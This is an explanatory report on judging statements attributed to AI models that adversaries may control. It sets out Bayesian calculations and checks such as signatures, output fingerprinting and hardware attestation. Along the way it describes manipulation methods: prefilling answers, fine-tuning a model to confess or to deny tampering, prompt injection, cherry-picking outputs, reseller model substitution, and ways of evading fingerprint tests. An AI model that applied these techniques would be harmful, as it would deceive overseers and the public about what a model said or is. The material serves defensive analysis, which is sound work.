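# Interpreting statements from an AI that may be under an adversary's control

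## What an adversary can control, and the statements that result

Whoever controls a large language model can shape what it writes on almost any subject, including itself and the company that built it. Suppose an AI company finds a post on a public forum, signed with the name of the company's model: "I failed my developer's safety tests in March. The company knew and released me anyway. They trained me to keep quiet about it. Regulators should take me offline." The post might be accurate. It might also come from someone who stole a copy of the model, a customer who told the model to play a whistleblower, or a person who wrote the post without using a model.

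Somebody has to decide how far to believe it. The word "overseer" here means a person or body responsible for a model who must decide what to make of its statements. An "adversary" is a party who controls the model, its inputs or its published outputs against the overseers' wishes. An adversary's control does not make a statement false. A thief who broke into the company's network might have taken real test results along with the model, and might publish them precisely because they are true and damaging. The trouble is that an adversary with a grudge would have published the post whether or not the company had lied, so its appearance proves little. (Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false.)

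### How a model produces a statement

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. RAND, a US research organisation, described them in a 2024 report as the learnable parameters that hold a model's core capabilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

When someone uses the model, software runs the text so far through the weights and gets a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights stay the same throughout. The output therefore depends on the weights, the input text and some randomness in the selection, so an adversary has only a few places to interfere.

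Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on new examples, which changes what the model says and does. A system prompt changes the input by adding standing instructions before a conversation, and readers of the answers usually never see them. A prefill is text that someone other than the model places at the start of its answer, which the model then continues.

Most leading companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets customers send text to the model and receive its answers. Others publish "open-weight" models that anyone can download, so an adversary can get the weights without stealing them.

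### Five kinds of control

An adversary who runs a stolen copy of a model chooses every question and removes the developer's filters and monitoring. Because the model's answers vary from one run to the next, the adversary can also repeat a question until one answer suits them. If an unaltered copy accuses its developer of lying in one answer out of a thousand, an adversary who asks 3,000 times has about a 95% chance of getting at least one accusation (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰), and can publish it and delete the other answers before anyone else sees them. Without further training, the adversary cannot easily change what the weights already contain. Stealing a copy also gives the adversary no control over the copies the developer still holds.

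An adversary can also fine-tune a model on examples in which it confesses to hidden flaws, producing a model that confesses to anyone who asks, without special instructions. A thief can do this, as can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, and some developers sell fine-tuning of their closed models. But the adversary cannot train in facts they don't have, so a confession about the March tests will have few correct details unless somebody also obtained the test records. Training on one set of questions also carries over unevenly to others, so a questioner who asks about the subject in an unusual way may still get the original answer.

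An adversary can instruct a model without stealing it. Any business that builds a product on somebody else's model can write a system prompt that assigns the model a name, an employer and a grievance. Outsiders can get a similar effect through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the model will read. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that the Chinese company MiniMax used prompt injections to try to make Claude Code, a programming tool from the US company Anthropic, treat itself as a MiniMax product. The advisory describes this only as an attempt. Such instructions don't change the model's weights, and their effect ends when they are removed. The model may also refuse to follow them because of its developer's training.

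Writing part of the model's answer is cruder and often works better. Suppose someone asks whether the company hid its test results, and the adversary starts the answer with "Yes, and the reason they hid them was". The most probable continuation is a reason, so the model will often supply one that is well phrased and entirely invented. Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can do this, and some companies have let API customers do it too. The adversary controls the opening exactly but has less control over the rest, because a model sometimes contradicts the opening a sentence or two later, with something like "Actually, I have no information about that." The adversary can easily get around this by ending the excerpt before the contradiction or running the model again.

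Impersonation requires no access to the model. A person can write a statement by hand, doctor a screenshot, or get a different model to imitate the real one. The impersonator controls every word but cannot reliably answer new questions as the real model would. The developer's server logs will not contain the conversation unless the impersonator has broken into them.

A capable adversary will combine these methods. For example, someone who has stolen a model can fine-tune it, give it a system prompt, prefill its answer and then edit the wording by hand.

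### Three kinds of statement

The forum post reads as one accusation, but its sentences need different treatment.

"They trained me to keep quiet about it" is a self-report, a model's statement about its own state, motives, instructions or history. "The company knew and released me anyway" is a claim about the world, which people can check without asking the model anything further. "Regulators should take me offline" is an appeal for an audience to act. Like other public declarations, it is persuasive because the speaker seems to have chosen to make it.

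The sentence about failing tests in March is phrased as a self-report, but the company's records can settle whether it is true, and the model's statement is weak evidence. Running a safety test does not change a model's weights, so the model ordinarily retains no trace of the test unless somebody later trained it on documents about the results or included those documents in its context. This applies whether the model is stolen or still under its developer's control.

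Of the adversary's methods, fine-tuning distorts self-reports the most. An adversary can train a model to describe its motives in almost any way, and there is often no outside record to check the description against. Prefills distort self-reports more than they distort other statements, because the adversary writes the admission and the model then adds plausible reasons for it. Instructions mainly distort self-reports about identity and orders, such as the model's name, its maker, whom it works for, and whether it has a system prompt.

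Public declarations suit an impersonator, who needs to write only one text and doesn't have to answer follow-up questions. An unaltered stolen copy of the AI is also most misleading in public declarations. The real weights produced each answer, but the thief chose the question and which answer to publish.

An adversary can use any of the five kinds of control to falsify an AI's claims about the world, for instance by giving the model forged documents to quote from. The harm is easier to contain, however, because investigators can check these claims without trusting the AI. If it alleges that the company hid a test result, they can look in the company's files.

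### How a captured model differs from a human captive

A model under an adversary's control can be compared to a prisoner reading a statement to a camera. Governments and families have long experience of interpreting such statements, and some of it applies to models. But models differ from prisoners in ways that help both the adversary and the people interpreting the statements.

Unlike kidnapping a person, stealing a model's weights leaves the original where it was. If the developer has a trusted copy, meaning a version in secure hands since before any suspected interference, the overseer can put the same questions to it and compare the answers. The adversary can also make copies. With a thousand of them, it can try a thousand different lines of pressure at once and rehearse the questions the overseer is likely to ask.

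A prisoner who is pushed too hard remembers it, gets tired, hardens or breaks down, and may contradict an earlier statement. A model starts each conversation from the same weights with no record of the last, unless someone has given it a store of past conversations, so an adversary can try one approach, wipe the conversation and try another for as long as the computers run. The answer the public sees will show no sign of the hundreds that came before it.

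Retraining is the biggest difference between an AI under an adversary's control and a human prisoner. A prisoner who reads out a false confession usually knows it is false, though some suspects do come to believe their own. That knowledge is why some prisoners have slipped in odd words or gestures, and why many retract once they are free. A fine-tuned copy of a model may retain no other version of events. The adversary can repeat the training until the model makes the desired statement to a friendly stranger, in a relaxed tone, with nobody instructing it. The conversation then contains no pressure, so a reader who looks for signs of strain will find none. Moving that copy back to the developer's servers would not produce a retraction either.

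### How real the threat is in late 2026

An adversary needs only ordinary access, or none, to instruct a model, prefill its responses or impersonate it. Fine-tuning an open-weight model is not much harder. Overseers should treat all of these as everyday possibilities.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading company's weights. One could still have happened, since a thief has every reason to keep quiet and the victim may not notice. The companies take the possibility seriously. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors it had put off training a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft.

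The 2024 RAND report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and defines five security levels for judging such safeguards, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, the security company that co-wrote the report. Level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting companies' internal models, puts frontier developers at roughly level 3, which protects against criminal syndicates and insiders but not attackers with greater resources. If that estimate is right, a determined state could probably steal a set of weights, and nobody can rule out that one already has.

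A state that stole a model's weights would probably not use them to publish confessions. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a quick overview of attackers' motives, Banerjee argues that thieves would rarely make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. That obstacle does not apply to propaganda, since generating a few thousand answers costs very little. But a post that convincingly came from stolen weights would reveal the theft, and a state that wanted the model for hacking or weapons research would be giving up a valuable secret for one news story. An unsigned accusation on a forum is therefore far more likely to come from a hoaxer or a customer with a system prompt than from a stolen copy. Before reading a statement, an overseer estimates the probability that an adversary determined what it says.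 This probability of control should rest mostly on the easier methods, such as hoaxes and system prompts.

News reports often confuse weight theft with distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. The distiller sends the original model many questions and trains the new model on the replies, without ever holding the original weights. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mostly Chinese actors of doing this to American models. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described the memo as being about intruders who break into US networks to extract models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Both articles use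 the term distillation, which does not require breaking into a network.

The fullest official account is the September advisory, in which the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words and word fragments) over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say much of the traffic went through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that get around regional restrictions and make requests hard to trace.

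Parts of the advisory warrant caution. The agencies write that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that they present no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies also place DeepSeek's collection between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among its targets, and those models were not released until August and September 2025. Distillation is also a common and legitimate technique, as the agencies acknowledge and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes.

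A distilled model is a different model from the original, so an overseer can't treat its self-reports as testimony about the original or the original's maker. It may still sound like the original, and may even give the original's name if enough of its training examples did, which makes it a good tool for impersonation. According to the Washington Examiner's report on Kratsios's memo, distilled copies fall short of the original's full capabilities, and their makers can strip out safeguards. Without those safeguards, a copy might accuse "its developer" of anything on request.

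A reseller that relays questions and answers can add its own system prompt or substitute a cheaper model, and the customer would see only the reply. The developer may also be altering replies. The agencies advise American companies to change their models' responses subtly when they suspect distillation and, SecureWorld reports, to do so without telling the account holder. The suggested changes include shallower reasoning and variations in style. These changes could mislead an investigator who tries to identify a model by its style, though they would not make it confess to anything. The risk is higher for an investigator who sends thousands of questions from a new account, because that looks much like distillation.

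## Calculating how much a statement should change belief

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

Suppose that, before seeing the forum post, an overseer gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the company hid a failed safety test. If the model is nine times as likely to make the accusation when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. If the model were equally likely to make it either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), the probability would stay at 10%.

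### Allowing for an adversary

The overseer usually doesn't know whether an adversary was involved, so the likelihood ratio has to cover both possibilities. It takes four estimates:

- c is the probability of control, estimated before reading the statement.
- t is the chance that a free model, meaning one that no adversary controls, makes the statement if the claim is true.
- f is the chance that a free model makes the statement if the claim is false.
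- a is the chance that a controlled model makes the statement, whether the claim is true or false. This includes a hoaxer who writes the text by hand.

If the claim is true, the statement can come about in two ways. The model may be free and make it, which has probability (1 − c)t, or an adversary may be in control and produce it, which has probability ca. The total is (1 − c)t + ca. If the claim is false, the same reasoning gives (1 − c)f + ca. Dividing the first total by the second gives

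likelihood ratio = [(1 − c)t + ca] / [(1 − c)f + ca]

This example uses invented values, t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and a = 0.95, to describe a fairly truthful model and an adversary who badly wants the accusation published.

| Probability of control (c) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the statement, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 4.9 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 16% |
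| 0.9 | 1.1 | 11% |

A 10% chance of control nearly halves the ratio because more than half of all false accusations would come from adversaries, even though they control only a tenth of the models. If the company hid nothing, the chance that a model is free and makes an accusation is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the chance that it is controlled and makes one is 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095.

Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* derives a formula of the same form for scientific instruments. The instrument is either fully reliable or a "randomizer", which gives a positive result with the same probability whatever the facts are. In their example, a positive result from an instrument with an even chance of being reliable raises belief in a hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%. An instrument certain to be reliable would raise it to 75%. If the adversary would publish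 the accusation regardless of the facts, the overseer learns no more from it than from a randomizer's result, even though the adversary does not choose words at random.

Some adversaries are more likely to make a claim if it is true, such as a thief who publishes only what the company's stolen files seem to confirm. The overseer would then need two values of a, the probability that the AI makes the statement if the adversary is in control. These might be 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The statement would still have a likelihood ratio of 3 even if the thief were certainly in control.

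Two overseers who agree on everything except c, the probability of control, can reach very different conclusions from the same post. If both start at 10%, the one who sets c at 0.1 will finish at 35%, while the one who sets it at 0.9 will finish at 11%. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use a Bayesian model to show that different initial views of a source's reliability can be enough to polarise people, even when they treat the hypothesis itself without bias. Overseers who disagree about a statement should therefore compare their estimates of c before arguing about the company.

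### Genuine answers, selected by an adversary

An adversary can get a high value of a without writing or altering a word. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, uses a biased coin to explain the problem. The coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky concludes that the probability that the coin favours heads could then be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

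The odds depend on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker picked those three flips in advance and would have reported them however they landed, each head doubles the odds, so they are 8 to 1 in favour of a heads bias. If the speaker always lists every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of a tails bias. If the speaker wanted to suggest a heads bias and would have named any three heads that turned up, the odds of a heads bias are only about 1.4 to 1, because even a tails-biased coin gives three or more heads in ten flips 70% of the time.

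A thief with an unaltered copy of a model is in the same position as that last speaker. Suppose the copy accuses its developer in one answer out of 100 if the developer did hide the test, and in one out of 1,000 if it didn't. If the thief asks once and publishes the answer regardless of its content, an accusation has a likelihood ratio of 10. But a thief who asks 3,000 times, as in the earlier example, will probably get at least one accusation in either case (the chance is nearly 100% if the developer hid the test and 95% if it didn't), so a published accusation has a ratio of only about 1.05.

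### The most that a statement can prove

Even if a free model always made the statement when the claim was true and never when it was false, the likelihood ratio would be limited, because an adversary could make the statement when the claim was false. If the adversary is nearly certain to make the statement, the limit is roughly 1/c, where c is the probability of control. The limit is about 10 when c is 10% and about 2 when c is 50%.

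D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, finds a similar limit for witnesses in court. The paper defines a "lie factor" as the chance that a witness reports a piece of evidence that doesn't exist, divided by the chance that the witness reports it when it does. The witness's report cannot multiply the odds of guilt by more than one over the lie factor, however damning the evidence itself would be. If the lie factor is 1/100, the report can multiply the odds by at most 100, even if seeing the evidence directly would multiply them by a million. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), which studies how language models weigh reports from others, applies the same kind of cap. A report from someone who tells the truth 80% of the time can multiply the odds by at most 4, which is 0.8 divided by 0.2.

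So a longer, angrier or more fluent confession does not get the overseer past the ceiling, because an adversary can produce one too. To get past it, the overseer has to reduce c or find details in the confession that investigators can check independently.

### Statements the adversary would not want

Suppose instead that the likely adversary is a competitor trying to discredit the company, and the model says that the company reported the March failure to regulators in full. A competitor would rarely allow that statement, so a = 0.01, with t and f as before. At c = 0.5 the likelihood ratio is about 8.3, nearly as high as the 9 for a model that is certainly free, and an overseer who began at 50% would move to 89%. Even at c = 0.9 the ratio is 5.2.

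The statement also changes the estimate of c, the probability that the model is controlled. If the claim was 50% likely to be true before the statement, a free model had a 0.5 probability of making the statement (the average of 0.9 and 0.1), while a controlled model had a 0.01 probability. A free model was therefore fifty times as likely to make the statement, so c falls from 50% to about 2%.

An accusation that suits the adversary instead raises the probability that the adversary controls the AI. With a = 0.95 and a 10% prior belief in the accusation, that probability rises from 10% to 37%. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) examines how the source affects the way people take a message and how the message affects what they think of the source. In an experiment by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, people at first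 lowered their estimate of a source's reliability when it supported an unlikely hypothesis, and the results fitted Bovens and Hartmann's model of how to revise such estimates.

In the likelihood-ratio formula, c must be the overseer's estimate from before reading the statement, because the formula already accounts for what the statement reveals about control. An overseer who reads the accusation, raises c from 10% to 37% and then puts 37% into the formula counts the same suspicion twice and gets 20% instead of 35%.

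A statement against the adversary's interest loses its advantage as evidence if it is likely enough to be a double bluff. The low value of a was a guess about what the competitor would do, and a competitor who knows that overseers trust awkward admissions can publish one deliberately, perhaps to earn trust for a more damaging statement later. If this possibility raises a from 0.01 to 0.5, the likelihood ratio at c = 0.5 drops from 8.3 to 2.3, and the statement leaves the probability of control at 50%. Whether the adversary would find the bluff worth the harm to its own interests depends on what it hopes to gain, which this calculation does not cover.

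### When the claim is about control itself

The formula assumes that an adversary is equally likely to be in control whether the claim is true or false. This is reasonable for a claim about the March tests, but it makes no sense for "I have been altered", which is itself about an adversary's interference. For that statement, the overseer can drop c and compare how often altered and clean models make it when asked.

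Suppose 98% of clean models say "I have not been altered", and so do 95% of altered ones. The likelihood ratio in favour of the model being clean is 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03. An overseer who put the chance of tampering at 1% before asking should put it at about 0.97% afterwards. The statement is nearly always true because most models are clean, but it is almost no evidence that a particular model is clean, since altered models say it nearly as often.

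An admission can be much stronger evidence. If 60% of altered models say "I have been altered" and only 2% of clean ones do, the likelihood ratio is 30, and a 1% suspicion becomes about 23%. That would justify a serious look at the model, but there is still a 77% chance that it is clean. This surprises people who take the 2% false-alarm rate to mean that the model is 98% likely to have been altered. Clean models outnumber altered ones 99 to 1 in this example, so most admissions are false alarms.

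The result depends heavily on the 60% admission rate, which an adversary can change. Someone who retrains a model to praise a government may not think to train it on questions about tampering, but a more careful adversary will add examples in which the model denies any interference. If that training cuts the admission rate to 5%, the likelihood ratio falls to 2.5, and an admission raises a 1% suspicion of tampering only to about 2.5%. An adversary who controls which answers the overseer sees can delete the admissions without any extra training.

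The false-alarm rate matters as much. If 10% of clean models made the admission instead of 2%, and 60% of altered models still made it, the overseer would end up assigning a probability of about 6% that the model had been altered. Experimenters have measured how often some altered models notice a change, and an overseer should use measured rates for both altered and clean models where they exist.

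### Why a discounted statement does not support its opposite

An overseer who concludes that a hostile party wrote a statement should return to their earlier belief, not move toward the reverse of the statement. At c = 1 the formula gives a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so belief in the accusation goes back to the 10% it started from. An overseer who first took the post as genuine, moved to 50%, and then discovered a hoax should go back to 10% and no lower. This drop only cancels evidence that the overseer should not have counted, though it can feel like evidence that the company is innocent. *Modelling Competing Legal Arguments using Bayesian Model Comparison and Averaging* (2019) treats witnesses in the same way, with testimony from a discredited source having little or no effect on belief in the hypothesis.

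The accusation would count in the company's favour only if adversaries made it more often when it was false than when it was true, which would take some knowledge of whether it was true. Someone who guesses coin flips at random is right half the time, and to be wrong every time they would need to know how each coin had landed. A hoaxer who knows nothing about the March tests is likewise guessing. Even a reliable liar tells an overseer little when the question has many possible answers, because ruling out one culprit or date leaves all the others.

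Reversing statements also gives the adversary a new way to steer the overseer. Yudkowsky's essay discusses a clever arguer hired to persuade a buyer that a particular box contains a diamond. A commenter on the essay points out that the arguer could deliberately argue badly for the wrong box, so that a buyer who treats bad arguments as evidence for the other side picks the box the arguer wanted. Similarly, an adversary who knew that an overseer disbelieved everything a captured model said could mislead the overseer by having the model tell the truth.

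A statement can be evidence against its own claim, but to recognise such a case the overseer needs evidence about how often clean and altered models make the statement. Suppose clean models volunteer "I have not been altered" 60% of the time, and altered models do so 95% of the time because an adversary trained them to. The statement would then multiply the odds of tampering by about 1.6.

### Why repetition adds so little

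An accusation can seem much more convincing when a model makes it in ten conversations rather than one. The table compares one model repeating an accusation with separate models making it independently, using the earlier numbers and a 50% probability of control. It generously assumes that a free model's answers are independent once you know whether the claim is true.

| Number of accusations | Likelihood ratio, one model repeating itself | Likelihood ratio, independent models |
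|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | about 290 |

If one model gives all ten answers, an adversary controls either all of them or none, so the later answers do almost nothing to rule out control. After the second answer, further repetition makes the accusation less likely to be true. A free model would fail to make a true accusation one time in ten, and a controlled model would fail to make the accusation only one time in twenty, so ten accusations in a row point slightly towards control. In practice, repetition is even weaker evidence, because a free model that has picked up a false belief in training will tend to repeat it.

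The right-hand column applies only if the sources are independent. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, which uses the same approach to sources, defines an independent source as one whose report is unaffected by what the other sources report. A thousand copies of one stolen model are not independent in this sense, and neither are twenty forum accounts run by one person. Models from different companies may not be either, if they all trained on the same false article. A second speaker's agreement adds no evidence if they would be just as likely to repeat the first speaker's claim whether it was true or false.

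Bovens and Hartmann found an exception in which a second report from the same source is stronger evidence than one from a new source. In this report's notation, this requires 2c(1 − a) to be greater than 1, so the source must be more likely than not to be unreliable, and an unreliable source must be unlikely to give that report. Two such reports in a row are then good evidence that the source is reliable. However, they assume an unreliable source chooses each report independently at random. An adversary who has decided on a double bluff can have the model repeat it as often as they like, so an overseer shouldn't rely on the exception.

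Another of Bovens and Hartmann's results fits captured models better. A second report from the same source, on a different point that supports the same hypothesis, can lower belief in that hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that the company habitually hides failed tests. A free model would allege any particular cover-up with probability 0.3 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false, while a controlled model would allege it with probability 0.95 either way. If the probability of adversary control, c, is 0.5, one allegation has a likelihood ratio of 1.25, but two allegations about different tests have a combined ratio of about 1.10. The ratio falls because the second allegation also makes adversary control more likely, and this outweighs the support it adds. A long list of allegations from one model may therefore support the hypothesis less than a single allegation would.

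Several modest pieces of independent evidence can justify a larger change in belief than one dramatic confession can. D'Agostini compares a single item of evidence that would multiply the odds by ten billion with ten independent items that would each multiply them by ten. The combined effect is the same if the evidence is certain. If the witnesses reporting it might lie or make mistakes, no report of the single item can multiply the odds by anything near ten billion, while the ten weaker reports lose little of their strength and together can still multiply the odds by nearly the full amount.

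Agreement on a strange detail can be especially persuasive. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter from Bovens and Hartmann's book on Bayesian epistemology, discusses why an implausible report from several independent witnesses sometimes warrants more confidence than a plausible one. Two liars who separately invent a test number will almost never choose the same one, so a match suggests that both witnesses saw the real document. But an adversary who writes the number into a system prompt can get it from every copy of the model, so the match is evidence only if the overseer knows that the speakers did not get the number from a shared source like this.

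## Establishing which model spoke and who was instructing it

An overseer can lower c, the probability of control, by finding out how a statement was produced, without judging what it claims. Suppose the overseer sets c at 50% for the forum post: 30 percentage points for a hoaxer who used no model, 15 for hidden instructions and 5 for altered or stolen weights. If a reliable check rules out the hoaxer, 20 points remain for control and 50 for no control, so c falls to 29%. If another check rules out hidden instructions, c falls to 9%. With the earlier values of t, f and a, the likelihood ratio of the accusation rises from 1.8 to 2.7 after the first check and to 5.1 after the second.

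It makes sense to first check whether a model wrote the text, since the other checks are pointless if a person did. The next checks are which weights produced it, what instructions the model had, and whether somebody edited the answer or picked it from many.

### Whether a model wrote the text

Moltbook, a forum supposedly only for AI agents (programs that use a language model to act with little supervision), opened in January 2026. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete. *Hacking Moltbook*, a review of the site by the security company Wiz, reports that Moltbook had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. About 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million registered agents. An exposed database also revealed every agent's login key, so anyone who found it could post as any of them. The reviewers were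 also able to edit an existing post, so a screenshot could show words the original agent never wrote.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish agents from people by the timing of their posts. The software behind the agents wakes each one on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so steady gaps between posts suggest the agent is following its schedule, and erratic gaps suggest a person is stepping in. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's gaps by their average. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous (a ratio below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (a ratio above 1). The rest were unclear. None of the six viral phenomena Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

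For any single account, the timing of posts doesn't reliably show whether a person prompted them, because an owner can prompt an agent at regular hours and a faulty server can make an unattended agent post erratically. A regular schedule also doesn't show that the agent chose its own message because, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out, owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

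A developer can make impersonation much harder by signing what its models write. Software computes a hash of the text, a short string that changes if anyone alters the text, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes attaching such a signature to every answer from an API, covering both the customer's request and the reply. A person without the key could not produce a correctly signed confession. Guan says the signature does not prove that the answer is true, that there was no hidden prompt, or that particular weights produced it. Guan has built only a prototype, and most genuine answers carry no signature, so an overseer should not conclude that a post is fake just because it is unsigned.

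### Which weights produced it

Asking a model for its name is close to useless for identifying it. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. When given a system prompt like one a reseller might write, every substitute model in the study claimed to be the model it was replacing.

Habits of wording and formatting are a better guide. A classifier trained on labelled samples can identify the source of a text, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that reached about 98% accuracy between different models. In the paper's own experiments, similar classifiers did no better than guessing at telling a model from a quantized copy, which stores its weights at lower precision to save money. Fine-tuned copies matter more to an overseer, and *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026)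 reports that closely related ones can be difficult to tell apart. A classifier might therefore recognise the company's model without revealing that someone had trained it to confess. The forum post is also only 28 words long, which gives a classifier very little evidence.

A developer can prepare to recognise stolen weights by training a hidden pattern into a model and later looking for it in suspected copies. But *SetPrint* (2026) notes that this does not work for models that are already out, so the developer has to add the pattern before the theft.

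Fingerprints can also pass from one model to another. When Tian had one model answer the first four turns of a conversation and a different model continue it, the second model picked up the first one's style. A classifier's detection rate fell from 97% to 72% when a DeepSeek model took over from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and from 87% to 54% when Anthropic's Haiku took over. An adversary could exploit this by starting with a genuine transcript and having another model write the confession.

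### Comparing a service with a reference model

An investigator who can question the suspect model repeatedly can use a stronger test. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) send the same prompts many times to a service and to a reference copy of the model the service claims to run. They measure how alike two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions at which both have the same word fragment or character. To measure how much the service's answers differ from the reference answers, they add together the average similarity within each set, then subtract twice the average similarity between the two sets.

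If both sets come from the same model, the result should be near zero, because answers match about as often across the sets as within them. If instead answers from the same source match at 40% of positions and answers from different sources match at 28%, the result is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.24. To check whether chance could explain this, the investigator can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets give a result at least as large.

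With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting quantized or watermarked models. It also had a better than even chance of detecting that a small Llama model had been through one round of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This is useful to an overseer because an adversary who trains a model to confess may also change its answers on unrelated subjects. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

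A failed test shows a difference but not its cause, which could be quantization, altered weights, a hidden system prompt or unusual settings. Auditors who check services for paying customers try to avoid flagging differences in settings, and *API-TAIL* (2026) deliberately treats default system prompts as legitimate. An overseer looking for hidden instructions cannot use that test unchanged, because it is designed to ignore them.

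Passing a test is weak evidence if the adversary interferes only some of the time. Cai and colleagues found that Gao's test did no better than chance when a service drew only 20% of its answers from a substitute model. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model. An adversary who wants a model to lie about one company can leave its other answers alone, so the investigator should ask about that company, in the words an ordinary user would choose.

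*API-TAIL* does better on partial substitution. It calculates how unlikely each answer would be from the claimed model, adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, and counts the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests and a substitute answering 10% of them, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 test conditions. It detected nothing in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The method needs the claimed model's weights, so for a closed model, only the developer or someone the developer trusts can use it.

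These problems are common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of 24 resold models failed a fingerprint test based on answers to selected questions. Two resellers' "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. To measure the error rates, the researchers set up six services, three that provided the advertised model and three that substituted another. The fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3% of cases without substitution and missed 5% of substitutions. A failure therefore multiplies the odds of substitution by about 32, and a pass divides them by about 19. Gao's test missed nearly 19% of substitutions, so a pass divides the odds only by about 5. These figures cover three simple kinds of substitution, and a provider that tried to evade the tests would probably be caught less often.

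Genuine models can also fail Gao's test, particularly late in a long conversation. Tian found that earlier turns change a model's answers so much that the test, which takes its reference answers from fresh conversations, usually rejected the genuine model for all nine models in the experiment. Tian instead sends the same conversation to the official model several times and ranks the suspect reply among the results by how typical it is. A genuine reply is equally likely to land at any rank, so replies that keep landing at the bottom suggest a substitute. After four turns and 16 calls to the official model, this method caught 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine conversations. An investigator with an alleged transcript should likewise replay it rather than ask the same question in a new conversation, because the earlier turns affect the answer.

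### Hashes and hardware attestation

Someone with access to the weights file can compute its hash and compare it with the hash of a trusted copy. If the hashes match, the files are identical, but a mismatch does not show whether the change was malicious, because harmless quantization alters the hash as well as malicious fine-tuning. Even a match does not show whether a server used that file to write a particular answer.

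Hardware attestation can fill that gap. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that is meant to keep out even the machine's operator. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, set out the basic procedure. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the hardware returns

attestation = Sign(hash of the code, random number)

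It signs with a secret key that the hardware protects. The verifier checks the signature with the corresponding public key, and the random number shows that nobody is replaying an old attestation.

This basic version covers the code that runs the model. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how to cover the weights too, using an open-source server program that hashes them as it loads them and adds the hash to the signed evidence. A verifier can believe the hash because they can read the program that computed it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) warns that not all deployments measure the model, so an overseer who receives an attestation should ask exactly what it covers.

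Cai and colleagues found that the protection reduced a small Llama model's output rate by about 15% when the server handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once. This slowdown is modest, and the bigger obstacle is that the provider has to cooperate.

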